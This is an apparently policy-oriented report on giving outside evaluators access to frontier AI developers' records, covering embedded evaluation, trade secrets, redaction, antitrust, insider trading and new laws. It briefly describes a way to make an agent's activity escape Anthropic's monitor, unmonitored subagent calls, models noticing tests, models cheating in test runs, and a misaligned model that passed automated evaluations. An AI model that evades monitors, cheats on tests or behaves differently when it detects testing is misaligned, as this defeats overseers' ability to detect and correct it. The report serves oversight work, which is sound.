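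The METR researcher found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look as if it came from a different program, and the monitor would then ignore it. A separate bug meant that calls made by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, were not monitored. METR thought the first flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Flaws like these also affect the results that a company reports, because a count of flagged actions omits everything the monitor didn't check. An auditor could confirm that every flagged case was authentic without discovering the gap.

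Embedded evaluators can check documents against what staff tell them and what the systems do. An engineer might mention a test that is missing from the list of results. Evaluators can also examine versions of a model saved during training. While OpenAI was training o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can later stop voicing such thoughts, so testing only the final version may miss a problem that was visible earlier.

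Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman of OpenAI later also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed only general support. None of these positions depends on the White House Accord.

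A continuous presence takes many more evaluators than a three-week pilot, and Anthropic's choice of Faculty alongside METR and SecureBio may help with the shortage. But Accenture has commercial ties to Anthropic, so Faculty's findings are an obvious place to try the kind of recheck used in Gujarat.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because developers change their systems so often that findings soon go out of date. The US nuclear regulator similarly stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Charnock and colleagues also want detailed public reports on AI developers at least every quarter, and a reason whenever a company refuses an evaluator's request for information.

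Continuous access also has drawbacks. Evaluators who share an office with staff for a year may become less willing to criticise them, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' coworkers outside the developer periodically review the findings. Employees may guard their words or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Companies also worry that courts could demand the evaluators' records. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

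### Comparing developers from the inside

An embedded evaluator learns a lot about one developer, which will want to keep that knowledge from its competitors. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. The risk is greater for someone who works in the office and overhears conversations. Charnock, Williams and colleagues discuss one remedy, a cooling-off period before an evaluator may join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

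A developer could bar its embedded evaluators from working inside another developer at the same time. This would protect its secrets, but it could leave nobody able to see both developers' results. Suppose evaluators inside one company report that its model cheated in 3% of test runs, and evaluators inside another report 6%. Readers could not tell whether the models behaved differently or the evaluators counted cheating differently.

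The effect of such a rule depends on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, much as a METR researcher had done at Anthropic. Both exercises uncovered previously unknown weaknesses. A rule covering only individuals would let METR send different people to each company with the same test plan, while a rule covering organisations would force it to choose one company.

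Separate teams would need to check that they grade alike. A coordinator could invent 50 transcripts, 10 of which contain cheating, and send them to both teams. If one team catches nine and the other catches five, the second team's reported rate of cheating is probably too low. If it reported 3%, the true rate might be about 6%, assuming it raises no false alarms. Neither team would need to see the other company's records.

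Company mergers offer another model. Before a deal closes, the parties can put commercially sensitive information in a "clean room", an isolated environment that logs all access and prevents anyone from removing material. Teams embedded at two developers could bring their figures to a clean room, where a small group embedded at neither would compare them and take out only the agreed conclusions. Alternatively, an oversight body could receive unredacted reports on every developer, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3. It could compare developers without embedding anyone, but would need their consent or legal powers.

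Evaluators could also move from one developer to the next after a cooling-off period. This is the weakest option for comparing developers' models, because the second developer's would be a year newer than the first's.

The shared test plan with invented transcripts looks like the best place to start. It needs the least new infrastructure, and it would make each team's findings more informative on their own, because a report of no cheating means little unless readers know how much cheating the team would have caught.

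Cotra's case for producing and publishing evidence applies even to evaluators who work inside the developer, because access alone does not supply that evidence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus", which Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not identify as severely misaligned, although it readily misbehaved in a simulated attack. An evaluator could have read every record of the automated tests, found the records authentic and complete, and still reached the wrong conclusion about the model. Evaluators therefore need time and computing power to run their own tests, as well as permission to read the company's.

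Evaluators also need the company to respond. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want each developer to make a senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI gave METR its reasons for rejecting recommendations, and METR published its own tally showing which requests OpenAI never fully met.

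## Trade secrets, control of publication and competition law

Outside evaluators who read a developer's records learn things the developer wants to keep from its competitors, and sometimes from everyone. Trade secret law protects part of this material, and the contracts evaluators sign usually protect much more. Competition law separately restricts rivals from exchanging sensitive information, even when all of them are willing.

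### What makes information a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects business, scientific and technical information if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, similarly protects information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it.

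Under both laws, the value has to come from the secrecy. Suppose a developer finds a way of prompting that raises its model's score on hacking tasks from 40% to 60%. A competitor could copy the method the same day, so its secrecy is clearly valuable. If the same model cheated in 5% of its test runs, a competitor's sales staff might use that fact, but its engineers could not use it to build a better model. The developer has a somewhat stronger argument for protecting the cheating rate as a trade secret in the EU, where the directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if its unlawful acquisition is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests.

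US trade secret law can protect a record of failures, such as a list of twenty elicitation methods that did not work, because the list would spare a competitor from trying them. A developer may therefore have a strong claim over the failed attempts behind a score but hardly any claim over the score itself.

Trade secret law does not forbid independent discovery. If Gray Swan tests a released model and gets the same score that the developer kept private, the developer cannot accuse Gray Swan of taking a trade secret, although the developer's terms of use may restrict testing.

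A trade secret stays protected when a developer shows it to an auditor who has promised confidentiality, so developers ask for a non-disclosure agreement first. The law excuses some people who break that promise. The EU directive shields a person who reveals a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity, if the aim is to protect the general public interest. The US act gives immunity to employees and contractors who tell a government official or a lawyer, in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not cover an evaluator in the US who published an alarming result that revealed no violation of law.

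### Sorting the evaluation record

Applying the legal test to each part of an evaluation record gives roughly the ranking below. A court might rate some parts differently.

| Part of the record | Claim to secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation methods and agent software | Strong | A competitor could copy them and improve its own model at once |
| Training data, training environments, model design | Strong | They are expensive to develop and useful to any rival |
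| Unpublished test items | Strong | They cost money to write, and publication would spoil the test |
| Complete transcripts | Strong | Competitors could train on them or infer methods from them |
| Scores of unreleased models | Strong until release | They reveal what the developer is about to sell |
| Short transcript excerpts, grader instructions | Moderate | The claim depends on how much method they reveal |
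| Number of runs, exclusions and reruns | Weak | A competitor can do little with them |
| Score of a released model on a public test | Weak | Anyone can run the test |
| Pass or fail against a published threshold | Weak | The reader learns one fact about a standard that is already public |

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deceptive behaviour in models, considers data from training environments a concern mainly when a developer shares it in bulk. A random sample of 50 environments might therefore satisfy an auditor without revealing much.

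The hardest conflicts concern elicitation, because readers need to know how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's capabilities, but the method is one of the developer's best-protected secrets. The report can often describe the effort without revealing the method. For example, it can say that the model had five attempts per task, with 100 million tokens each, and used the company's strongest in-house agent software, which would not tell a competitor how to rebuild that software.

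A score that is sensitive before a model's release may be harmless afterward. An evaluator could therefore ask for an end date on each redaction and restore the figure once the model is released.

### What contracts add

Most evaluators accept much broader duties than trade secret law would impose. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. In one, "Confidential Information" covers anything about the company's business or technology that the tester gains access to, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement. Another requires testers to submit publications for OpenAI's written approval. These clauses easily cover a pass or fail result on its own, which trade secret law would barely protect.

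One of the excerpted agreements ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain secret. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on publicly available versions of the technology. Two years is a long wait in this field, but after that OpenAI would have to show that a result was still a trade secret to keep the evaluator from disclosing it.

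### The talks of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as October 5, both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, according to one person.

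Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

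Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, has closer commercial ties to the company than METR does, and so has more reason to please it. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Faculty will also need the company's approval to publish.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The signatories ask for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. Charnock and colleagues, citing the AI Evaluator Forum, add that evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and payments that depend on the outcome.

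Those conditions rule out a right of approval but may allow a narrow right to redact, which Charnock and colleagues recommend combining with full editorial control for the evaluator.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears of them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company published in September. A delay makes sense when a report would help attackers, and security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. There is less reason to delay a finding that a risk rating was wrong, because nobody can exploit it. An agreement should therefore set the length of the delay in advance and limit it to findings that could help an attacker.

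### What OpenAI's evaluators can publish

Evaluators' recent agreements with OpenAI differ considerably from one another.

| Assessment | What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | What evaluators can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face incident (July–August 2026) | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | Whether the redactions mattered to the conclusions |
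| METR and Redwood Research, internal monitoring (July–August 2026) | Sensitive information, with only a broad summary published | Nothing about individual redactions |
| Apollo Research (from November 2026) | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce (from December 2026) | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused |

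The gap between private and public findings was widest in the monitoring exercise. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can disclose major redactions, so that statement did not describe all of its agreements.

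In the Hugging Face investigation, besides making redactions, METR and Redwood edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but that their judgement calls were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Redaction rules could not prevent this caution, because the evaluators applied it themselves.

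*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement. Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions a test that is missing from the files, Apollo would have to find a record of it or ask OpenAI to confirm that it took place before publishing this. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's rights to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

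Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has editorial control of its report but may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only in-house. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the complete, unredacted findings, including these results, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Control over staff also affects what evaluators can report. OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that no assessor has access to the company's Slack messages. Von Arx said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no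 standards yet exist for such assessments and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

### Approval, redaction or appeal

Requiring the developer's approval before publication gives the company the most protection, and a company that has this control may open more of its records. It also guards against leaks that an evaluator cannot foresee. A date, a chip count and the length of a training run may each look harmless, but together they could reveal a training method, and perhaps only the developer's staff would notice. However, the requirement affects reports even if the developer never refuses approval, because evaluators have a reason to leave out whatever is most likely to delay it, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

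A developer with a right to redact has to object to particular words, and the auditor can still publish its conclusions without some of the evidence. Much depends on the permitted grounds for redaction. Amodei proposed allowing it for material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not for findings that are simply unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is the broadest of these grounds, since almost any bad result could cost a company sales. The trade secret test would be stricter, because the developer would have to explain what a competitor could do with the passage.

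A redaction statement helps readers decide how far to trust the remaining text, but it does not replace the removed evidence. If an evaluator reports that a redaction was material and the developer disagrees, readers have to judge who is right without seeing the passage.

A neutral person would settle disputes over redactions. The European Commission does something similar in competition investigations, where a hearing officer outside the investigating team rules on disputes over business secrets. An AI evaluator and a developer could name a retired judge with a technical adviser, give each side a week to argue, and agree that a disputed passage stays in the report unless the judge upholds the redaction. The judge would have little to read if the evaluator contested only the redactions that affected its conclusions, perhaps five out of 40.

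An appeal exposes the secrets to one more outsider, and it may be hard to find someone with the right skills and no ties to either side. Transluce can take disagreements over access and redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can overrule managers, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI and so is not neutral.

A dispute in December 2026 showed the need for a neutral person who can compare an auditor's requests with the access agreement. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had narrowed the whole assessment to part of the training of one model. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer, which included the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff. Infobae's *OpenAI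 y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Outsiders therefore could not judge the argument.

The best arrangement probably lets the developer redact only for trade secrets, security and legal duties, requires a published statement, and provides an appeal for redactions that the evaluator considers material. If a developer insists on approving a new firm's reports, the agreement could limit that right to the first report and let the firm tell readers that the developer had it.

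### Why rivals may not simply pool their results

Even developers with generous publication rules have to consider competition law before they send results to the same intermediary. Companies compete partly because they do not know what their rivals will do next. A developer that fears a competitor will release a stronger model next month has reason to hurry, cut prices and spend more on research. If it learns that the competitor's unreleased model is no better than its own, it has less reason to do these things, and customers are worse off. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can both prohibit exchanges of this kind of information, even without an agreement on prices.

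Sending the information through a third party does not remove the competition-law risk. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a US appeals court let a claim proceed against oil companies that had compared their pay for professional staff through surveys compiled with an outside consultant's help. The intermediary can be liable too. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had helped chemical companies run price-fixing cartels, although it sold no chemicals itself. An honest safety auditor's work is very different, but its lawyers will still consider the ruling.

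The risk to competition depends on what information is shared. Competitors learn little about a developer's plans from a released model's cheating rate, but an unreleased model's scores or launch date could change what they do. Trade secret law and competition law therefore often cover the same information, though for different reasons. A developer may consent to share its trade secrets with a rival, but the two companies cannot waive the public's interest in competition.

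Developers can usually send results to an auditor with little competition-law risk if nothing sensitive comes back. Privately sending each developer a comparison with its unnamed rivals would help it find its weaknesses, but this is riskier than publishing the same comparison because only the competitors would have it. An intermediary's private feedback to a developer should cover only that developer's own results.

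### Testing a four-developer pool

In policy statements on health care issued in 1996, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs, which they would not normally challenge if the surveys met certain conditions. For many years, lawyers in other industries relied on the same conditions to check companies' plans. Suppose the four developers in the federated-query example had sent their cheating figures to an intermediary on the timetable of METR's 2026 pilot.

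| Condition in the safety zone | Four-developer pool | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | The intermediary does | Yes |
| The data are more than three months old | The assessment period ended on March 16 and the report came out on May 19, about nine weeks later | No |
| At least five companies contribute to each statistic | Four | No |
| No company supplies more than 25% of a statistic | Developer B supplied 20,000 of 40,000 runs, or 50% | No |
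| Nobody can identify one company's figures | A competitor might subtract its own figures and estimate the rest | Doubtful |

Waiting until mid-June would have made the data old enough. Adding a fifth developer would not have solved the problem with B's share, because B's 20,000 runs would make up no more than 25% only if the total reached 80,000. The newcomer would have to supply 40,000 runs, or 50% of that total. Two newcomers with 20,000 runs each would just satisfy the rule. It would be simpler to give every developer equal weight, so that each of five developers would supply 20% of the average however many tests it ran. With four developers, each would supply exactly 25%, but the pool would still be one company short of the minimum of five.

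An exchange outside the zone was not automatically illegal. A court would weigh its likely harm to competition against its benefits, and the benefits of publishing a cheating rate would probably outweigh the harm. METR's pilot carried less legal risk than the hypothetical pool because it published its findings to everyone and avoided prominent comparisons between companies.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, calling them too permissive on information sharing, and the FTC followed that July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Later enforcement suggests a stricter view of how old shared data should be. In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. It would let the company train the software on competitors' non-public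 data only if the data were at least 12 months old. Rents are a much more obvious competition concern than models' cheating rates, but an auditor that applied the same delay would be reporting on models that developers had already replaced.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors set no such numerical zone for information exchange. Instead, they direct companies to consider how sensitive, recent and detailed the information is and how concentrated the market is, and they suggest independent trustees and clean teams as safeguards. A market with a handful of frontier developers is highly concentrated. An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, is indispensable to those benefits, and leaves real competition in place. The organisers of a joint audit could argue that it meets these conditions, but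 they would have to explain why less detailed or older figures would not be enough.

### An exemption for AI safety

Neither US nor EU competition law appears to contain an exemption written for AI safety results. An exemption needs legislation, so guidance would be easier to obtain. In June 2023, Anthropic urged US regulators to issue guidance on the safety coordination that antitrust law permits.

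Congress has passed an antitrust exemption for a related subject, the sharing of information about cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies exchange this information for security purposes, but it still forbids price-fixing. Congress let the law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before renewing it, so companies cannot assume that it will always be in force. The exemption might cover a software flaw that a model found during a hacking test, but it would be hard to apply it to the share of runs in which the model cheated.

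The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. A similar agreement could cover an AI safety audit, but the government would control the terms, and developers could object if officials asked for more than an evaluation requires.

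A narrower exemption could protect only transfers to a qualified auditor and the publication of agreed findings. Developers would still be unable to exchange raw results with one another, which the audit doesn't require. Until such an exemption exists, an intermediary can submit its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. The review takes time, but it would be worthwhile if one letter covered an exercise repeated every quarter.

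### Courts and audit records

A court can order disclosure of an evaluation even if the evaluator and developer have agreed to keep it confidential. In 2020, a US court ordered Capital One to give customers who had sued it a data breach report by its consultant, the security firm Mandiant. US law protects documents that a party prepares because of litigation, but Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the court found that it would have commissioned a similar report even without the litigation.

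An independent AI audit is even harder to protect from disclosure, because its purpose is to inform the public or guide the developer. If the developer's lawyers hired the evaluator and directed its work, the claim to secrecy would be stronger, but the lawyers would also control the audit.

The question may come up soon. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The state's lawyers could well ask for the evaluators' notes and for private reports such as the 61-page one on OpenAI's monitoring.

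Under one of OpenAI's published contract excerpts, a tester may disclose what a court orders, provided it makes diligent efforts to limit the disclosure, seeks confidential treatment and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A judge can then restrict who reads the material, for instance to the lawyers and their experts.

Evaluators may respond to the risk by writing less down, and then nobody can check their work. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary audits also give an advantage to developers that refuse evaluators, because those developers avoid creating records that a court can demand. A law requiring audits of every frontier developer would remove that advantage.

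### Results that move share prices

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so an unpublished finding about its models could now be inside information. Google and Meta were already listed when they joined METR's pilot, but a serious finding about one model would affect their value far less than Anthropic's, because they have large businesses outside AI models.

In US law, information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. If a finding created a 30% chance of a release delay that would cut the company's value by 10%, the expected loss would be 3%, which most investors would want to know about.

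An evaluator who has promised confidentiality may not trade on such a finding or pass it to someone who will. The ban should also cover competitors' shares. In 2024 a jury found a biotechnology employee liable for insider trading after he learned that his employer was being sold and bought options in a similar company. An intermediary that reads four developers' records could learn something from OpenAI's results that would move Anthropic's share price. It should keep a list of everyone who sees unpublished findings and forbid them to trade in any AI developer's securities.

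US rules also stop listed companies from giving material information privately to investors and analysts, but they allow disclosure to people who have agreed to keep it confidential. Sharing it with an auditor under a non-disclosure agreement therefore poses little difficulty. When a draft report circulates to several companies a week before publication, as METR's did, dozens of people become insiders for that week. A shorter review by a few named lawyers, followed by publication to everyone at once outside trading hours, would reduce the risk.

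A stock market listing may also encourage developers to report results more completely. The main US securities anti-fraud rule generally does not make a company liable for staying silent, but it does cover misleading half-truths. If Anthropic published a favourable hacking score and left out an unfavourable one from the same month, shareholders could argue that they had been misled. The rule therefore gives a listed developer a reason to report both results or neither.

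### Safeguards and what they cost the audit

A clean team is a small group that may see competitors' sensitive information because its members take no part in commercial decisions. In a joint audit, each developer could appoint two lawyers to check the draft for secrets and keep it from its product and research staff until publication. The lawyers may not recognise a technical secret, or may redact too much out of caution. If the auditor also uses a clean team to compare developers, its other staff cannot check the comparison, so at least two team members need to grade the same sample independently.

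Cooling-off periods limit the information that auditors carry from one developer to another. Suppose an auditor sends the same six people to four developers for four months each, the length of Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, and the developers require a year's gap between competitors. The four visits would take 16 months and the three gaps another 36, so the comparison would take 52 months. Four separate teams working at the same time could finish in four months, but they would need 24 qualified people.

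Rules against taking a job with a competitor make evaluators harder to recruit, since the rules exclude some of their best-paid options. Charnock and colleagues observe that, under strong restrictions, evaluators might pose less risk in some respects than a developer's own employees, who may be able to move straight to a competitor. California, where many of these companies are based, voids most contracts that bar people from taking a job, so a cooling-off clause signed by an individual evaluator there may be unenforceable. A commitment by the evaluator's organisation not to assign that person to a competitor is more likely to be enforceable.

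Supervised reading rooms keep documents on the developer's premises. In US patent cases, experts inspect source code on the owner's secured computers and cannot take copies away, and every inspection is logged. Bank inspectors from the European Central Bank get a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. For the monitoring exercise, OpenAI similarly gave the two researchers an escort and company devices that never left the building.

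Reading long evaluation records in a reading room is slow. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, so a reading room for transcripts needs computing power and agents that the auditor can configure. The developer should not be able to see the log of the auditor's searches, because it would reveal which problem the auditor suspects. An outside custodian could hold the log and open it only if someone alleges a leak.

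Supervision can also discourage employees from speaking openly. Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators were discussing whether staff should observe embedded teams. An observer can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but few engineers would describe an unreported test in front of a manager's delegate. Observers could watch evaluators handle documents and leave during interviews.

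A developer would restrict an audit less by letting evaluators read widely on site and checking only the notes and drafts they take out than by limiting what they can read. Custodians of sensitive health data check researchers' results in this way. The developer's check would still need narrow grounds for objection and a deadline, or it would in effect become a right to approve publication.

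## Laws and pledges that open results to outsiders

Most outside access to developers' records depends on their consent, so developers can usually refuse an evaluator's terms. Governments have begun to limit that choice. The EU and three US states have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose some evaluation results, and Congress is considering a stronger law. Six companies also signed a voluntary pledge at the White House in September 2026. Most of the disclosures required by law go to officials. Only Illinois has passed a law requiring developers to hire an independent auditor, and the first audits are more than a year away.

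| Instrument and status | Who can see private results | Independent auditor | What the public sees | Protection of secrets | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act. Law, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Only if the Commission appoints one | No evaluation results | Officials and experts must keep them confidential | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
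| EU Code of Practice. Voluntary code under the AI Act | The EU's AI Office | Yes, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to manage risk | Companies can cut sensitive details from the summaries | Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way |
| California SB 53. Law since January 1, 2026 | A state emergency office, in summary | No | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Redactions, with reasons | Up to $1 million per violation |
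| New York RAISE Act. Law, in force from January 1, 2027 | A state office, in summary | No | Much as in California | Much as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315. Law, in force from January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | The auditor, and state officials in summary | Yes, every year | Much as in California, plus audit results | Redactions, and confidentiality duties for the auditor | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
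| White House Accord. Pledge | The company's auditor and board | Yes | Nothing required | The company decides | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act. Proposed | Auditors, licensed verifiers, the Commerce Department and the Attorney General | Yes | Summaries and redacted reports | Redactions on listed grounds, some open to official review | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's draft bill. Proposed, not introduced | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Yes, periodically | Reports on new models | Press reports gave no terms | Press reports gave no penalty |

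### The European Union

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models and keep technical documentation that includes the results. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand this documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Its request must state a purpose and a deadline.

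The Commission can fine a developer for supplying incomplete information as well as for refusing to supply it. When OpenAI assured METR that it knew of nothing that directly contradicted METR's core results, a false answer would mainly have put OpenAI's reputation at risk. If a developer with annual revenue of €20 billion left out a bad result that the Commission had requested, the fine could be up to €600 million.

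If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) describes draft rules for these evaluations that the Commission issued on March 12. Evaluators could get the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily offer similar access, but to evaluators they choose. If employee access includes the company's archive of test runs, the experts could compare old records with new tests.

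The Commission could also require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. This would reduce a weakness of federated queries, which is that the developer may be able to work out what the evaluators suspect.

The draft's rules on independence are looser than those for medicines or food. The Commission would consider an expert's ties to the developer, such as contracts, over the previous 12 months. The EU's medicines agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and its food safety agency requires experts to declare interests from the past five years. Uuk wants stricter rules and public declarations of interest, but would waive the limits on past ties until August 2028 because so few people can do the work.

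Article 78 requires officials and appointed experts to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The March draft had no rule on publishing findings, so the public would have no right to learn, for example, that a developer had misreported a score. Uuk recommends publishing a summary after every evaluation. The final regulation may differ from the draft on any of these points.

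Companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025. Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted report on each new model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Five samples can show what a test looked like, but they are too few to measure how often a model cheated. If a model cheats in 5% of runs, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The developer also draws the samples, so the office has to trust that they are random.

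Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model too, unless it is similar to, and at least as safe as, a model already assessed, or a genuine search finds nobody suitable. These evaluators mainly run new tests and do not check the developer's old ones. Companies attach the evaluators' reports to their own as far as confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, so the AI Office cannot count on a Meta report in the same format, though it can still use Article 91 to demand the results.

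### Three state laws on one template

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and duties, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they cover any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

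California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, a written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report with the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of outside involvement. Normally every three months, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use in-house. This gives officials some information about models that outsiders cannot test yet, but developers write the summaries themselves. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed text for five years.

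An earlier, stronger version of New York's RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate in 2025, would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Lawmakers also passed an audit requirement but quietly removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. A 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373*, would add outside verifiers with access to unredacted documents.

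Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on July 6. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third-party auditor each year (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

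The auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept to its own framework. Suppose two developers' models each solve 60% of the tasks on the same hacking test, and neither developer adds safeguards. Developer A's framework requires extra safeguards above 45%, and B's requires them above 70%. A's auditor will report a violation and B's will not, although the models scored the same. The audit may even encourage vague frameworks, because an auditor would struggle to show that a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

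Such an audit can still give the auditor access to evaluation records. If a framework commits the developer to certain tests on every release candidate, the auditor can ask for the records and notice if one is missing. The developer can more easily keep worrying results out of the audit if they come from a test the framework doesn't mention.

DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given the state's attorney general that right, according to LegiPlex. In Illinois, a developer could redact an auditor's severe criticism so that neither the state nor the public reads it, provided that the developer can justify the redaction.

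### The White House Accord

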